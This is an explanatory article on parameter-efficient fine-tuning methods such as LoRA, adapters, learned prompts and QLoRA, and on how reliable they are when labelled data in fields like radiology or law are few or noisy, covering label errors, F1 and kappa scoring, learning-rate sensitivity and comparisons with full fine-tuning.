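# Parameter-efficient fine-tuning for specialised fields: how reliable it is when training data is small or noisy

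## What is parameter-efficient fine-tuning, and what would make the result reliable?

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning is a family of methods for adapting a large language model to a particular task or field, such as radiology, contract law or materials science. Engineers start with a model already trained on an enormous amount of general text, keep most or all of its parameters fixed, and train only a small set, usually newly added ones. This costs much less than retraining the whole model, which makes it attractive to hospitals and university groups. But these users tend to have few examples labelled by a specialist, and they often add examples labelled by software, some of them wrongly.

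### From a pretrained model to a tuned one

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a computational system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "so long and thanks for", it assigns a high probability to "all" and a low one to "of". Strictly, it works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Large models are neural networks, and their behaviour depends on their parameters, the numbers that training sets. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens. During this pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next token of real text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token.

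BERT and its relatives predict a missing word from the words on both sides of it. Researchers mostly use them to classify text or pick out terms, not to write, and they are far smaller than today's chat models. Many experiments on wrong labels use these models, so it matters which kind of model the researchers tuned in each experiment.

Prompting and fine-tuning are two ways to adapt a pretrained model to a new task. Prompting puts instructions, sometimes with a few worked examples, into the model's input. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and its effect ends with the conversation. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on examples of the new task, each pairing an input, such as a hospital report, with the desired output, such as the label "fracture present".

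Full fine-tuning can change every parameter in a model. For models with hundreds of millions or billions of parameters, this requires high-memory graphics processors, long training runs and a lot of energy (*Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Medical Text Summarization*, 2026). Parameter-efficient methods update only a small subset of the parameters or add a limited number of new ones (*Advances in Large Language Models for Medicine*, 2025). The best known is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to a fixed weight matrix. The trained add-on is called an adapter.

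### Why specialised fields want tuned models, and why they lack labels

One reason is vocabulary. In a materials paper, "cell" can mean a battery cell or the repeating unit of a crystal, and the same compound may appear as "lithium cobalt oxide", "LCO" or "LiCoO2". *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning and Large Language Models* (Sundaram, Prusty and Batra, 2026) gives these examples and also describes the need for a fixed output format. Every record in a materials database must have the same fields (material, property, value, unit), but a prompted model's output can change with the wording of the prompt.

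Patient privacy is a further concern for hospitals. Sakai and Lam (2026) name it as a particular difficulty of the field in *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification*. A hospital can run an open-weight model, whose developer releases the parameters, on its own computers, so no report leaves the building.

Running cost also matters. Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, processed 1,200 radiology reports with GPT-5.3 Chat, a large commercial model, for US $21.80. ALBERT, a relative of BERT that they had adapted by ordinary fine-tuning, processed the same reports for one cent. The difference is trivial for a single batch, but for a collection of some ten million publications, the order of magnitude Sundaram and colleagues give for the materials literature, it can determine whether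 the work is done at all.

Labels are hard to obtain in specialised fields because they often require expert knowledge. Reading a radiology report correctly takes such knowledge, which *Impact of hospital-specific domain adaptation on BERT-based models to classify neuroradiology reports* (2025) calls "a scarce and expensive resource". James (2026) writes in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to measuring agreement between annotators, that legal text also often needs domain experts, because others may misinterpret its specialised concepts. Untrained annotators can label the mood of film reviews well enough, but not radiology reports or legal text.

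### A few hundred expert labels, or many thousand automatic ones

Weng and colleagues' hospital reports illustrate this choice. Their hospital in Taiwan keeps a list of alarming words, such as "fracture", "infarct" and "pneumothorax" (air trapped around a lung), and its software highlights them so that someone acts quickly. The highlight is useless if the sentence reads "no evidence of fracture". The researchers therefore wanted a model that recognises when a report denies a finding, and they needed reports with the denials marked to train it.

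A physician in postgraduate training took three hours to label 100 reports. At that pace, labelling the 4,200 reports in the training set would take 126 hours, or 63 if practice doubled the speed. GPT-5.3 Chat could label all of them for an estimated US $76.40, after a radiologist had spent six to twelve hours refining the prompt. At the same rates, a physician could label 300 reports in nine hours, and the model could label 10,000 for about US $180.

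Before large language models, automatic labelling systems searched reports for keywords and applied hand-written grammar rules. Such rules are cumbersome to design, and according to *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (2026), the rule-based labels in ChestXray14, a large X-ray collection, proved much less accurate than first reported. Rule-based labels can also be combined with expert ones. In *CheXbert*, Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) trained a BERT model first on the output of a rule-based labeller and then on a small set of expert annotations. When one system's labels are used to train another model, the labeller is called the teacher and the model is called the student.

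### Random and systematic label errors

The two sources contain different kinds of mistakes. A tired physician who occasionally clicks the wrong box makes random label errors, which occur regardless of what the report says. A keyword rule that marks "metastasis" as present wherever the word occurs makes systematic label errors, which recur wherever the text has a certain feature. This rule mislabels every report containing "(–) Metastasis", a radiologist's shorthand for "no metastasis".

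The difference matters because training compares each guess with the label supplied, and has no access to the truth. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the supplied label, so a probability of 0.70 costs 0.36 and a probability of 0.30 costs 1.2. Take a group of similarly worded reports, and let q be the share of them labelled "present". If the model assigns probability p to "present" for all of them, the average penalty is

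−[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)],

which is smallest when p equals q. Suppose now that every report in the group really does describe a fracture and that random errors have flipped a tenth of the labels. Training pulls p towards 0.9. The model still gives the right answer, only with less certainty. But if a rule has labelled every "(–) Metastasis" as present, q is 1, and training pulls the model towards complete certainty in the wrong answer.

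The argument assumes that the model treats similar reports alike, but a model with enough freedom can memorise each report together with its label, errors included. The argument also requires enough similar reports. With five similar reports and a 20 per cent rate of random error, wrong labels will outnumber right ones about 6 per cent of the time; with fifty-one reports the chance is negligible. Random errors therefore do most damage where data are scarce. Adding data doesn't fix systematic errors, since more reports from the same labeller repeat the same mistake.

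### Scoring a tuned model

Researchers measure how good a model is on a held-out test set, which consists of labelled examples that they used neither for training nor for any choice made during training. Weng and colleagues, for instance, set aside 1,200 of their 6,000 reports for the test and another 600 for deciding when to stop training. The second set is needed because someone who tries twenty settings and keeps the one that scores best on the test set has in effect tuned the model to that set. *Evaluation of text classification* (2008), a textbook chapter, warns that accuracy on new data will then be much lower.

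Who labelled the test set matters just as much. If the keyword rule also supplied those labels, a student model that reproduced the rule's mistake on "(–) Metastasis" would be marked correct, so the test set needs expert labels to reveal the error.

Two small tables in the same textbook chapter show why the choice of score matters. The counts below come from those tables, with two findings from hospital reports replacing the unnamed classes. Each of the 1,000 reports may contain one finding, both or neither.

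| Model's answer | Expert's label | Pneumothorax | Fracture | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Present | Absent | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Absent | Present | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Absent | Absent | 970 | 890 | 1,860 |

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is 98 per cent for both findings. But the model misses half the pneumothorax cases, and a program that always answered "absent" would also score 98 per cent on that finding.

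Precision and recall show the difference. Precision is the share of the model's "present" answers that are correct, which is 10 out of 20 (0.5) for pneumothorax and 90 out of 100 (0.9) for fracture. Recall is the share of true cases that the model finds, and with these counts it has the same values. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR / (P + R), which is closer to the lower one. Here it is also 0.5 for pneumothorax and 0.9 for fracture.

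There are two ways to reduce these to a single number. Macro-F1 averages over the classes, so rare ones count equally: (0.5 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.70. Micro-F1 pools all the cases first. In the pooled column, precision and recall are both 100 out of 120, so micro-F1 is 0.83, close to the score for fracture because fractures supply most of the positive cases. (When every case has exactly one label, micro-F1 equals accuracy.) Reporting only micro-F1 can hide a failure on the rare finding, which may well be the urgent one. Macro-F1 shows the failure but is less stable, because with only 20 true cases of pneumothorax in the test set, finding one more raises recall by five percentage points.

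Training also introduces chance, because each run involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. A number called the seed fixes these choices. Weng and colleagues trained each configuration with three seeds, which also determined which reports went into the smaller training sets. If scores vary by 0.02 from seed to seed, one run of each method is not enough to establish a difference of 0.01 between two methods.

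Experts disagree too, and the usual measure of how much is Cohen's κ, which corrects for the agreement two people would reach by luck:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe).

Po is the share of cases on which the two annotators agree, and Pe is the share expected by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. If the pneumothorax column is read as the answers of two radiologists, they agree on 98 per cent of reports. But each marks only 2 per cent as positive, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98, or 96.08 per cent, and κ is only 0.49. For fracture, with the same raw agreement, κ is 0.89. When annotators mark passages of text instead of whole reports, researchers often treat one person's marks as the answer key and compute the other's F1.

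Two of the researchers each marked the same 1,000 hospital reports, and their agreement was very high (κ = 0.957). But James stresses that agreement shows consistency, not correctness. Two radiologists working from the same flawed guideline will agree on the same wrong label.

### What "reliable" means for a tuned model

A reliable tuned model must be right on new cases labelled by experts, which in practice means good macro-F1 and micro-F1 scores on a held-out test set. Those scores should also barely change if the model is tuned with another seed or another few hundred examples from the same source. This matters because a hospital that can afford to tune a model only once has to use the result of that run, which may be worse than the average over many.

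The model should be well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 0.9, about nine in ten should be correct, so that a radiologist can spend the available time on the doubtful ones. Finally, tuning should not make the model worse at other tasks, such as following instructions unrelated to radiology.

A model can meet one of these requirements and fail another. The program that always answers "absent" is perfectly stable. A student that has learned its teacher's mistake over "(–) Metastasis" may repeat it under every seed, with a probability near 1, and if that shorthand is rare in the test set, micro-F1 will hardly drop. A test set of radiology reports cannot reveal damage to the model's other abilities, however carefully experts have labelled the reports. Finding that damage requires separate tests on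 the same model before and after tuning.

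## How do low-rank updates, adapters and learned prompts change a model?

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which represent each token as a vector (a list of several thousand numbers in a large model) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately. Both consist mainly of large matrices of parameters, or weights, that multiply the vectors. Parameter-efficient methods keep these weights fixed and train additions to the model. Low-rank updates add a correction to some of the matrices, adapters add small new layers between the existing ones, and learned prompts add extra vectors in front of the text.

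### LoRA step by step

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, start from a single weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, which turns an input vector x into W₀x. They keep W₀ fixed and compute

h = W₀x + (α/r) B A x.

A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The rank r is much smaller than d or k, and α is a constant that the engineer chooses. Multiplying x by A gives r numbers, and multiplying those by B gives a vector as long as W₀x. At rank 1, A is a single row, and its product with x is one number that measures how strongly some pattern occurs in the input. B is then a single column, which the model adds to the output in proportion to that number. At rank 16, the update can use sixteen such pairs of rows and columns.

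A square matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, A and B have 4,096 × 16 parameters each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.78 per cent of the original. The count grows in proportion to the rank, so at rank 256 it would be 12.5 per cent.

Hu and colleagues guessed that the change a model needs for a new task is simple enough to fit into a few such pairs. They tested this by training GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, to turn English questions into database queries (the WikiSQL task). With LoRA on two matrices per layer, accuracy was 73.4 per cent at rank 1 and 73.5 per cent at rank 64. But they wrote that retraining the whole model could certainly beat a small rank if the new task were in a language absent from pretraining.

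Before training, engineers fill A with random numbers and B with zeros. The product BA is then zero, so the model starts out behaving exactly like the pretrained one. If both matrices were random, training would start from a randomly disturbed model. Training adjusts each matrix using its gradient, which measures how small changes to the matrix affect the penalty. Each matrix's gradient contains the other matrix as a factor, so if both were zero, both gradients would be zero and neither matrix would ever change. With only B at zero, B changes in the first step and A begins to change after that.

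An algorithm called an optimiser makes these changes. The usual one, Adam, stores running statistics for every parameter it trains, so keeping most parameters fixed saves a lot of memory. For GPT-3, LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

Engineers also have to choose which matrices to update. The attention part of each layer has four: the query and key matrices, which determine how much one token draws on another, the value matrix, which determines what it takes, and an output matrix. Hu and colleagues usually adapted only the query and value matrices and left the feed-forward part unchanged. Spreading the same number of parameters over two matrices worked better on WikiSQL, where rank 4 on query and value together scored 73.7 per cent and rank 8 on the query matrix alone scored 70.4. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) tuned LLaMA 7B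 on general instructions and found that they needed LoRA on every attention and feed-forward matrix to match full fine-tuning, whereas the rank made no difference.

After training, an engineer can compute W₀ + (α/r)BA once and replace W₀ with the result. The new matrix has the same shape, so the tuned model runs exactly as fast as the original, and subtracting the product restores W₀. However, the merged model can't easily handle texts from different tasks in one batch. The engineer can instead keep the adapter as a separate file. For GPT-3 at rank 4, the adapter took 35 megabytes and the model 350 gigabytes, so a hundred tuned versions would take about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. A hospital could keep one base model and swap in one adapter for radiology reports and another for discharge letters.

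### Inserted layers

Two years before LoRA, Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, had added small new layers to BERT. Each takes a vector v of d numbers, shrinks it to m numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function f, expands the result back to d numbers and adds it to v:

v + U f(Dv).

D is the shrinking matrix and U the expanding one. With their constant terms, they have 2md + d + m parameters, or 132,160 for d = 1,024 and m = 64. Both start close to zero, so the new layer passes v on almost unchanged at first. Houlsby and colleagues put one such layer after the attention part and another after the feed-forward part of every layer of the model, and also retrained some small scaling parameters. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to these methods, cites later work in which a single insertion after attention did about as well as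 two.

On GLUE, a collection of general language tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, BERT-large with inserted layers came within half a point of full fine-tuning. The best width for these layers varied by task and was 256 for one of the larger datasets and 8 for the smallest. Training was unstable, so Houlsby and colleagues ran it five times with different seeds and kept the model that did best on validation data, the labelled examples set aside for choosing settings.

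Inserted layers also slow the model down. Engineers can't merge them into the existing matrices because they contain a nonlinear function, so the computer has to run them as extra steps. Hu and colleagues measured 19.8 milliseconds for one pass through GPT-2 medium on a single short text, and 23.9 or 25.8 with inserted layers, depending on the design. In batches of 32 texts, the delay was only 2 to 3 per cent, which would hardly matter to a hospital processing its archive overnight.

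### Learned prompts

A model converts a written prompt into vectors, one for each token. Prompt tuning replaces the written prompt with trainable vectors, say 20 of them, placed in front of the vectors for the text. Training adjusts their numbers directly, so they need not match any word in the vocabulary. If each vector has 4,096 numbers, that makes 81,920 parameters. Prefix tuning uses trainable vectors in every layer, which brings the count to 2.6 million for a 32-layer model. Both methods leave the model's weights unchanged, and the trained vectors influence the answer only through the attention that the text's tokens give them.

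These vectors take up room that the text could use, which is a disadvantage with long reports. They are also hard to train. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-3 got markedly worse with more than 256 extra vectors at the input, or more than 32 per layer. They suspected that a long string of artificial vectors makes the input too unlike the text of pretraining. Their results on WikiSQL and on MultiNLI, one of the GLUE tasks, were:

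| Method (GPT-3) | Trained parameters, millions | WikiSQL accuracy, % | MultiNLI accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning | 3.2 | 63.1 | 88.6 |
| Prefix tuning | 20.2 | 70.1 | 89.5 |
| Inserted layers, narrow | 7.1 | 71.9 | 89.8 |
| Inserted layers, wide | 40.1 | 73.2 | 91.5 |
| LoRA, low rank | 4.7 | 73.4 | 91.7 |
| LoRA, higher rank | 37.7 | 74.0 | 91.6 |

Scores varied between seeds by about 0.5 points on WikiSQL and 0.1 on MultiNLI. Prompt tuning scored clearly lower on both tasks, but wide adapters came close to LoRA. LoRA's inventors ran these tests and used validation data rather than a held-out test set, so the small differences are weak evidence that one method is better.

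### QLoRA: storing the fixed weights in four bits

LoRA reduces the memory needed for the optimiser's statistics, but the fixed weights must still fit in the graphics processor's memory. At the usual 16 bits each, 65 billion weights take up 130 gigabytes. QLoRA, from Dettmers and colleagues, stores each weight in 4 bits, which reduces this to 32.5 gigabytes plus some overhead.

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Trained weights tend to follow a bell curve around zero, so QLoRA places the 16 values close together near zero, where most weights are, and further apart at the extremes. The software divides each matrix into blocks of 64 weights, rescales each block to a standard range and rounds every weight to the nearest permitted value. It also stores each block's scaling factor in compressed form. Whenever the model needs a matrix, the software converts it back to 16 bits, but the rounding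 errors remain. A and B stay at 16 bits, and training them can compensate for some of these errors.

QLoRA reduces the memory needed to fine-tune the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA from more than 780 gigabytes to less than 48. To see whether the rounding reduced accuracy, Dettmers and colleagues tuned LLaMA models of four sizes on two sets of general instructions and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. QLoRA averaged 53.1 per cent and 16-bit LoRA 53.0. The researchers also found that the stored weights of a 7-billion-parameter model took up 5,048 megabytes and the LoRA matrices 26, so lowering the rank saves little memory.

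QLoRA has since been used in specialised fields. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026), for example, applies it to describing what proteins do. Shakya, Khaneja and Wagholikar (2025) compared it with LoRA on clinical text in *For clinical data extraction, QLoRA attains accuracy close to LoRA*. They tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to extract 13 kinds of information, such as diagnoses and medication, from published case summaries. They trained on 54,000 summaries and tested on 6,000, which they describe as manually labelled. All three versions had rank 256 on every linear layer.

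| Version | Graphics processors | Peak memory, GB | Training time, hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, 16-bit weights | 4 | 35.1 | 29.0 |
| QLoRA, 8-bit weights | 3 | 37.0 | 40.2 |
| QLoRA, 4-bit weights | 2 | 23.9 | 42.7 |

LoRA reached an F1 of 0.78 on medical terms, where a term counted only if it matched the label exactly. QLoRA scored one to four points lower than LoRA, depending on the measure, but 8 to 14 points higher than the untuned model. This small loss relative to LoRA did not appear on MMLU. Shakya and colleagues trained each version only once, at a single learning rate, so part of a gap this small could come from chance or the choice of learning rate. They report that QLoRA took 28 to 32 per cent more training time, but the hours in their table work out at 39 to 47 per cent more.

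### Rank, α and the learning rate

The learning rate η sets how far each training step moves the parameters. In the simplest optimiser, each step subtracts η times the gradient from the parameters. Suppose the penalty is ½λθ² for a single parameter θ, where λ measures how sharply the penalty curves. The gradient is λθ, so each step multiplies θ by (1 − ηλ). If η is below 2/λ, θ shrinks towards zero, the best value. If η is above 2/λ, each step overshoots by more than the last and training breaks down. If η is tiny, θ barely moves before training ends. In a real model, the curvature differs by direction, and the largest curvature limits how high η can be.

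LoRA can fail when the learning rate is too low or too high. Because B starts at zero, the update grows slowly, and at a low learning rate training may end before the update is large enough to have much effect. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) calls this the small-gradient issue and notes that LoRA typically needs a learning rate 10 to 100 times higher than full fine-tuning does. But each of LoRA's two matrices multiplies the other's gradient, so as both grow, a learning rate that was safe early in training can become too high.

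In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to tune Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, on 100,000 mathematics problems at different learning rates. Accuracy rose from 6.9 per cent at a learning rate of 0.000011 to 20.5 at 0.00063, then fell to 13.3 at 0.002 and zero at 0.0063. When He and colleagues tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to recognise duplicate questions, F1 fell abruptly from 88 at a learning rate of 0.0001 to zero at 0.0005.

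The factor α/r multiplies the whole update, so it acts much like a second learning rate. Hu and colleagues found that with Adam, tuning α is roughly the same as tuning the learning rate, and they left α alone. This catches people out when they change the rank. With α fixed at 16, going from rank 8 to rank 128 cuts the factor from 2 to 0.125. He and colleagues tried rank 128 on Llama-3.1-8B with two values of α, and scored it on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics:

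| α at rank 128 | Learning rate 0.0001 | Learning rate 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 71.7% | 76.1% |
| 256 | 76.6% | 1.3% |

Testing α = 256 at only one learning rate would be misleading, because it seems to ruin the model at the higher rate but looks clearly better at the lower one.

The rank sets how many separate corrections LoRA can make to a matrix, and harder tasks seem to benefit from a higher rank. With the best learning rate for each, rank 128 scored 1.1 points higher than rank 8 on GSM8K and 3.3 points higher on a programming test. A higher rank also makes it easier for the model to memorise wrong labels.

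A small dataset makes the learning rate harder to get right because it allows few training steps. With 300 reports in batches of 16, one pass through the data is only 19 steps. When He et al. raised the batch size to 256 on the same data, which also leaves fewer steps, LoRA's score on GSM8K fell from 72.7 to 65.3.

### Do the newer variants beat plain LoRA?

Researchers have published dozens of modified versions of LoRA, many with large reported gains. DoRA, for example, trains the size of the weights separately from their direction. PiSSA starts A and B from the strongest components of W₀ instead of from random numbers and zeros. LoRA+ gives B a higher learning rate than A, and RaSA shares part of the rank between layers. The reported gains are hard to compare because each group used its own code and settings. Lee and colleagues reviewed 64 earlier papers and found that 46 reported results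 at a fixed learning rate.

In January 2026, He and colleagues compared 20 LoRA variants in one codebase, running more than 3,000 experiments at many learning rates. They tuned Llama-3.1-8B at rank 8 on 100,000 mathematics examples and tested it on GSM8K. At a very low learning rate, the variant LoRA-GA scored 64.1 and plain LoRA scored 52.8. But plain LoRA reached 75.51 at its best learning rate, and the best variant, LoRA+, reached 75.59. On the programming test, only two variants beat plain LoRA, both by a small margin. Much of the improvement that earlier papers reported over plain LoRA probably came from running plain LoRA at too low a learning rate.

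With RoBERTa, RaSA averaged 81.37 on GLUE against 79.66 for LoRA, but more than half of that lead comes from one of the nine tasks, WNLI. RaSA scored 56.34 there, the same as several variants whose training had collapsed and which gave the same answer to every question. Houlsby et al. had left WNLI out of their own tests because no system at the time could beat always giving the more common answer. Without WNLI, RaSA's lead is 0.9 points. He et al. also used a single seed and, for GLUE, reported the best test score from ten passes through the data, which amounts to choosing on the test set, so a lead of under a point is not convincing.

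Lee and colleagues ran a separate comparison a month later, with nine variants, four models of 0.6 to 13 billion parameters and three runs per setting. Once they tuned the learning rate for each method, the best scores were within one to two percentage points of each other. The best learning rates differed a lot. PiSSA's was about a tenth of plain LoRA's, and the steepest curvature at its starting point was about ten times higher, as the 2/λ limit would suggest. They also mention LoRA-One, a variant they did not test, whose developers searched learning rates thoroughly and still reported a gain of about 2 per cent.

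Variants can also take more time and memory. He and colleagues found that, on the same job and hardware, plain LoRA took 4 hours 42 minutes and 30 gigabytes of memory, while DoRA took 9 hours 19 minutes and 53 gigabytes. A hospital would do better to use the extra time to try several learning rates with plain LoRA. However, neither study tested medical or legal text, and the main experiments of Lee and colleagues used between 15,000 and 104,000 training examples. A hospital with only 300 labelled reports would have to hold some back from training to choose the learning rate.

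## Does low-rank tuning match full fine-tuning when examples are few?

Full fine-tuning can change a model's weights in any way, while LoRA can make only low-rank changes, which are built from a few pairs of rows and columns. Given unlimited data, full fine-tuning should therefore do at least as well. With a few hundred examples, the extra freedom may help little, and it may even hurt if the model overfits. Most researchers who compared the two methods trained on 4,000 examples or more, with few or no wrong labels.

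### What researchers believed by 2025

In the best-known early comparison, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024), full fine-tuning did better than LoRA. The study tuned Llama-2-7B on about 110,000 programming question-and-answer pairs, using the best learning rate it found for each method, and tested the models on the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. Full fine-tuning solved 49.7 per cent. LoRA solved 35.8 per cent at rank 16 and 41.7 per cent at rank 64, and matched full fine-tuning only at rank 256. The gap was much smaller on school mathematics, where LoRA at rank 64 scored 62.4 per cent and full fine-tuning scored 64.2. Hu and colleagues had guessed that a new task needs only a low-rank change to the weights, but the changes made by full fine-tuning had a rank 10 to 100 times higher than LoRA usually uses. LoRA did less damage to the model's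 other abilities, although *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found the reverse at high learning rates.

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports more favourable results. The company's researchers tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512, again trying many learning rates for each setting. On small and medium-sized instruction datasets, LoRA learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning did and reached the same average loss. According to the paper, this requires applying LoRA to all the layers, especially the feed-forward ones, and using an adapter with enough capacity for the information in the data.

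The second condition can be checked roughly by comparing how much LoRA can store with how much the data contains. Earlier work found that a neural network can store about two bits per parameter. Memorising fine-tuning text typically takes at most about one bit per token. Rank-1 LoRA on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, so it can store about 6 million bits. Rank 4 can store about 24 million, and rank 8 about 48 million.

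An experiment by Baseten (2025), a company that tunes and runs models for customers, fits these numbers surprisingly well. Baseten tuned a model to write medical notes, using examples with about 1,000 tokens of output each. Ranks 8 and above kept up with full fine-tuning at every training set size, while ranks 1 and 4 fell behind at 30,000 examples, or roughly 30 million bits. The fit may be partly luck, since the estimate is crude and depends on the size of the model.

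By the same arithmetic, if a small hospital has 300 reports with ten yes-or-no labels each, the labels hold at most 3,000 bits. Even rank 1 has far more capacity than it needs to learn from them, but this also gives it enough capacity to memorise every label.

### Five thousand examples without label errors

In September 2026, three Baseten researchers published a much wider comparison, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026). They tuned nine models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on four customers' tasks, which they labelled security, leasing, support and docs. Each run made one pass through 5,000 examples at one of two batch sizes. They compared low-rank and full fine-tuning at the best learning rate for each, which gave 72 matched pairs.

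Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower penalty on validation data in all 72 comparisons, but the differences were tiny. LoRA at rank 64 achieved a median of 98 per cent of full fine-tuning's improvement over the untuned model. With standard settings, the gap in average penalty was 0.008 for the smallest Qwen3 model and 0.003 for the largest. Because the penalty is a logarithm, a gap of 0.008 means the fully tuned model typically gave the correct token a probability about 0.8 per cent higher, such as 0.504 instead of 0.500.

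A difference this small may not affect the quality of the answers. The researchers also scored the models on tests they had built with the customers, using the language model GPT-5.5 as the grader. With models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, LoRA clearly beat full fine-tuning on the leasing task and roughly tied with it on the support task.

Higher ranks helped up to about 64. On models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the penalty was 0.006 to 0.010 higher at rank 8 than at rank 64, and rank 32 came within 0.003 of rank 64. Rank 128 doubled the number of trained parameters but lowered the penalty by less than 0.001. However, the researchers kept α at 32 and the learning rate at 0.001 throughout, so each doubling of the rank also halved the factor α/r, which could explain part of the levelling-off.

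O'Neill and colleagues built their training data to be free of label errors. A model drafted an answer, an evaluator graded it and explained what was wrong, and the model revised the draft until it passed. This keeps contradictory labels from distorting the comparison between methods, but it also limits how far the results apply to noisy data. The researchers also point out that the final test uses the same standard as the evaluator, so it can't reveal the evaluator's mistakes.

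They also varied the number of epochs, or passes through the data. With 5,000 examples, the loss on validation data was lowest after about two epochs and then rose in every run. After eight epochs it had risen by 40 to 120 per cent on the harder tasks. The graded quality of the answers held steady or improved over the same period, probably because the models became overconfident. Most answers can stay right while the loss rises sharply on the few that are wrong, since the loss on a token is 1.2 when the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.30 and 4.6 when it gives it 0.01.

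Training for more epochs also made the models worse at following instructions outside the task. On one test of this, Qwen3-8B scored 0.78 before tuning, 0.73 after two epochs of full fine-tuning on the support task, and 0.34 after eight. LoRA weakened this ability about as much as full fine-tuning did.

Two epochs is a sensible default for thousands of examples, but probably too few for hundreds. In batches of 16, two epochs over 5,000 examples make 625 training steps, while two epochs over 300 reports make 38. Short runs hurt LoRA most, because its update starts at zero and grows slowly. Thinking Machines found that LoRA's best learning rate was about 10 times that of full fine-tuning in long runs, and found some evidence that it was 15 times in runs of under 100 steps. A hospital with 300 reports will have to use its own validation data to choose the number of epochs.

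Larger batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning in a test on 10,000 reasoning examples, and a higher rank didn't help. Both methods did best with small batches.

### How a poor learning rate decides the comparison

A month after the Baseten comparison, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) showed in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* how easily such a comparison can go wrong. They tuned 400-million-parameter models to judge whether a request to a chatbot is safe. The training set had 29,095 human-labelled rows, and the annotators agreed on 74 per cent of the items. The main model was an encoder, which reads the context on both sides of each word, as BERT does. They ran each method with 15 seeds and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the recall on safe requests and the recall on unsafe ones.

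The first comparison used learning rates from earlier work, 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning scored 84.63 per cent and LoRA 82.57 per cent. Ten of the 15 LoRA runs scored below the worst full fine-tuning run, so a few failed runs don't explain the gap.

The researchers then tried six learning rates for each method on validation data, with five seeds per rate.

| Learning rate, relative to the first choice | LoRA, % | Full fine-tuning, % |
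|---|---|---|
| One eighth | 86.3 | 85.9 |
| One quarter | 86.9 | 86.8 |
| One half | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| The same | 83.6 | 86.6 |
| 2.5 times | 80.5 | 84.8 |
| 5 times | 68.0 | 83.2 |

LoRA and full fine-tuning both scored best at a quarter of the learning rate that the researchers had first chosen. At the original rate, LoRA scored 3.4 points lower and full fine-tuning only 0.2 points lower. When the researchers repeated the test with the better rates, on data that they hadn't used for the search, LoRA scored 84.45 and full fine-tuning 84.07. They had decided in advance to treat scores within two points of each other as equivalent, and these differed by 0.38.

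Full fine-tuning was therefore less sensitive to a bad setting, which is an advantage when there is too little validation data to search for a good one. Copying a learning rate from another project is a poor substitute for that search. O'Neill and colleagues found that 0.001 was the best LoRA rate for almost every model, twenty times the best rate in the safety experiment. Much of that difference probably comes from the factor that multiplies the update. O'Neill and colleagues used 32/64, or 0.5, while Alderete and colleagues divided by the square root of the rank and used 64/√16, or 16.

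The gap also depended on what the model was trained to write. In the same study, the researchers trained a decoder, a model that generates text from left to right, to give its verdict as a word. At the original learning rates, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2.65 points. They then had an 8-billion-parameter model write a one-sentence reason for each human label, and trained the decoder to give the verdict followed by the reason. LoRA gained 4 points and matched full fine-tuning at about 82.7 per cent. A fixed sentence of the same length gave no gain, and reasons taken from other requests with the same label gave 60 per cent of the gain. Some of the 4 points may again come from a poor learning rate, because verdict-only LoRA improved by 1.67 points when the researchers halved the rate.

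### Why training fewer parameters might give steadier results

The argument that LoRA's results should vary less from run to run resembles a standard result for linear regression. Suppose a regression has k adjustable coefficients and n examples, and that chance scatters the measured values with variance σ². Fitting that scatter then adds, on average,

σ²k/n

to the squared error of the predictions. With 300 examples, ten coefficients add a thirtieth of σ², and 150 coefficients add half of it. Fewer coefficients mean that the result depends less on which examples happened to be in the sample.

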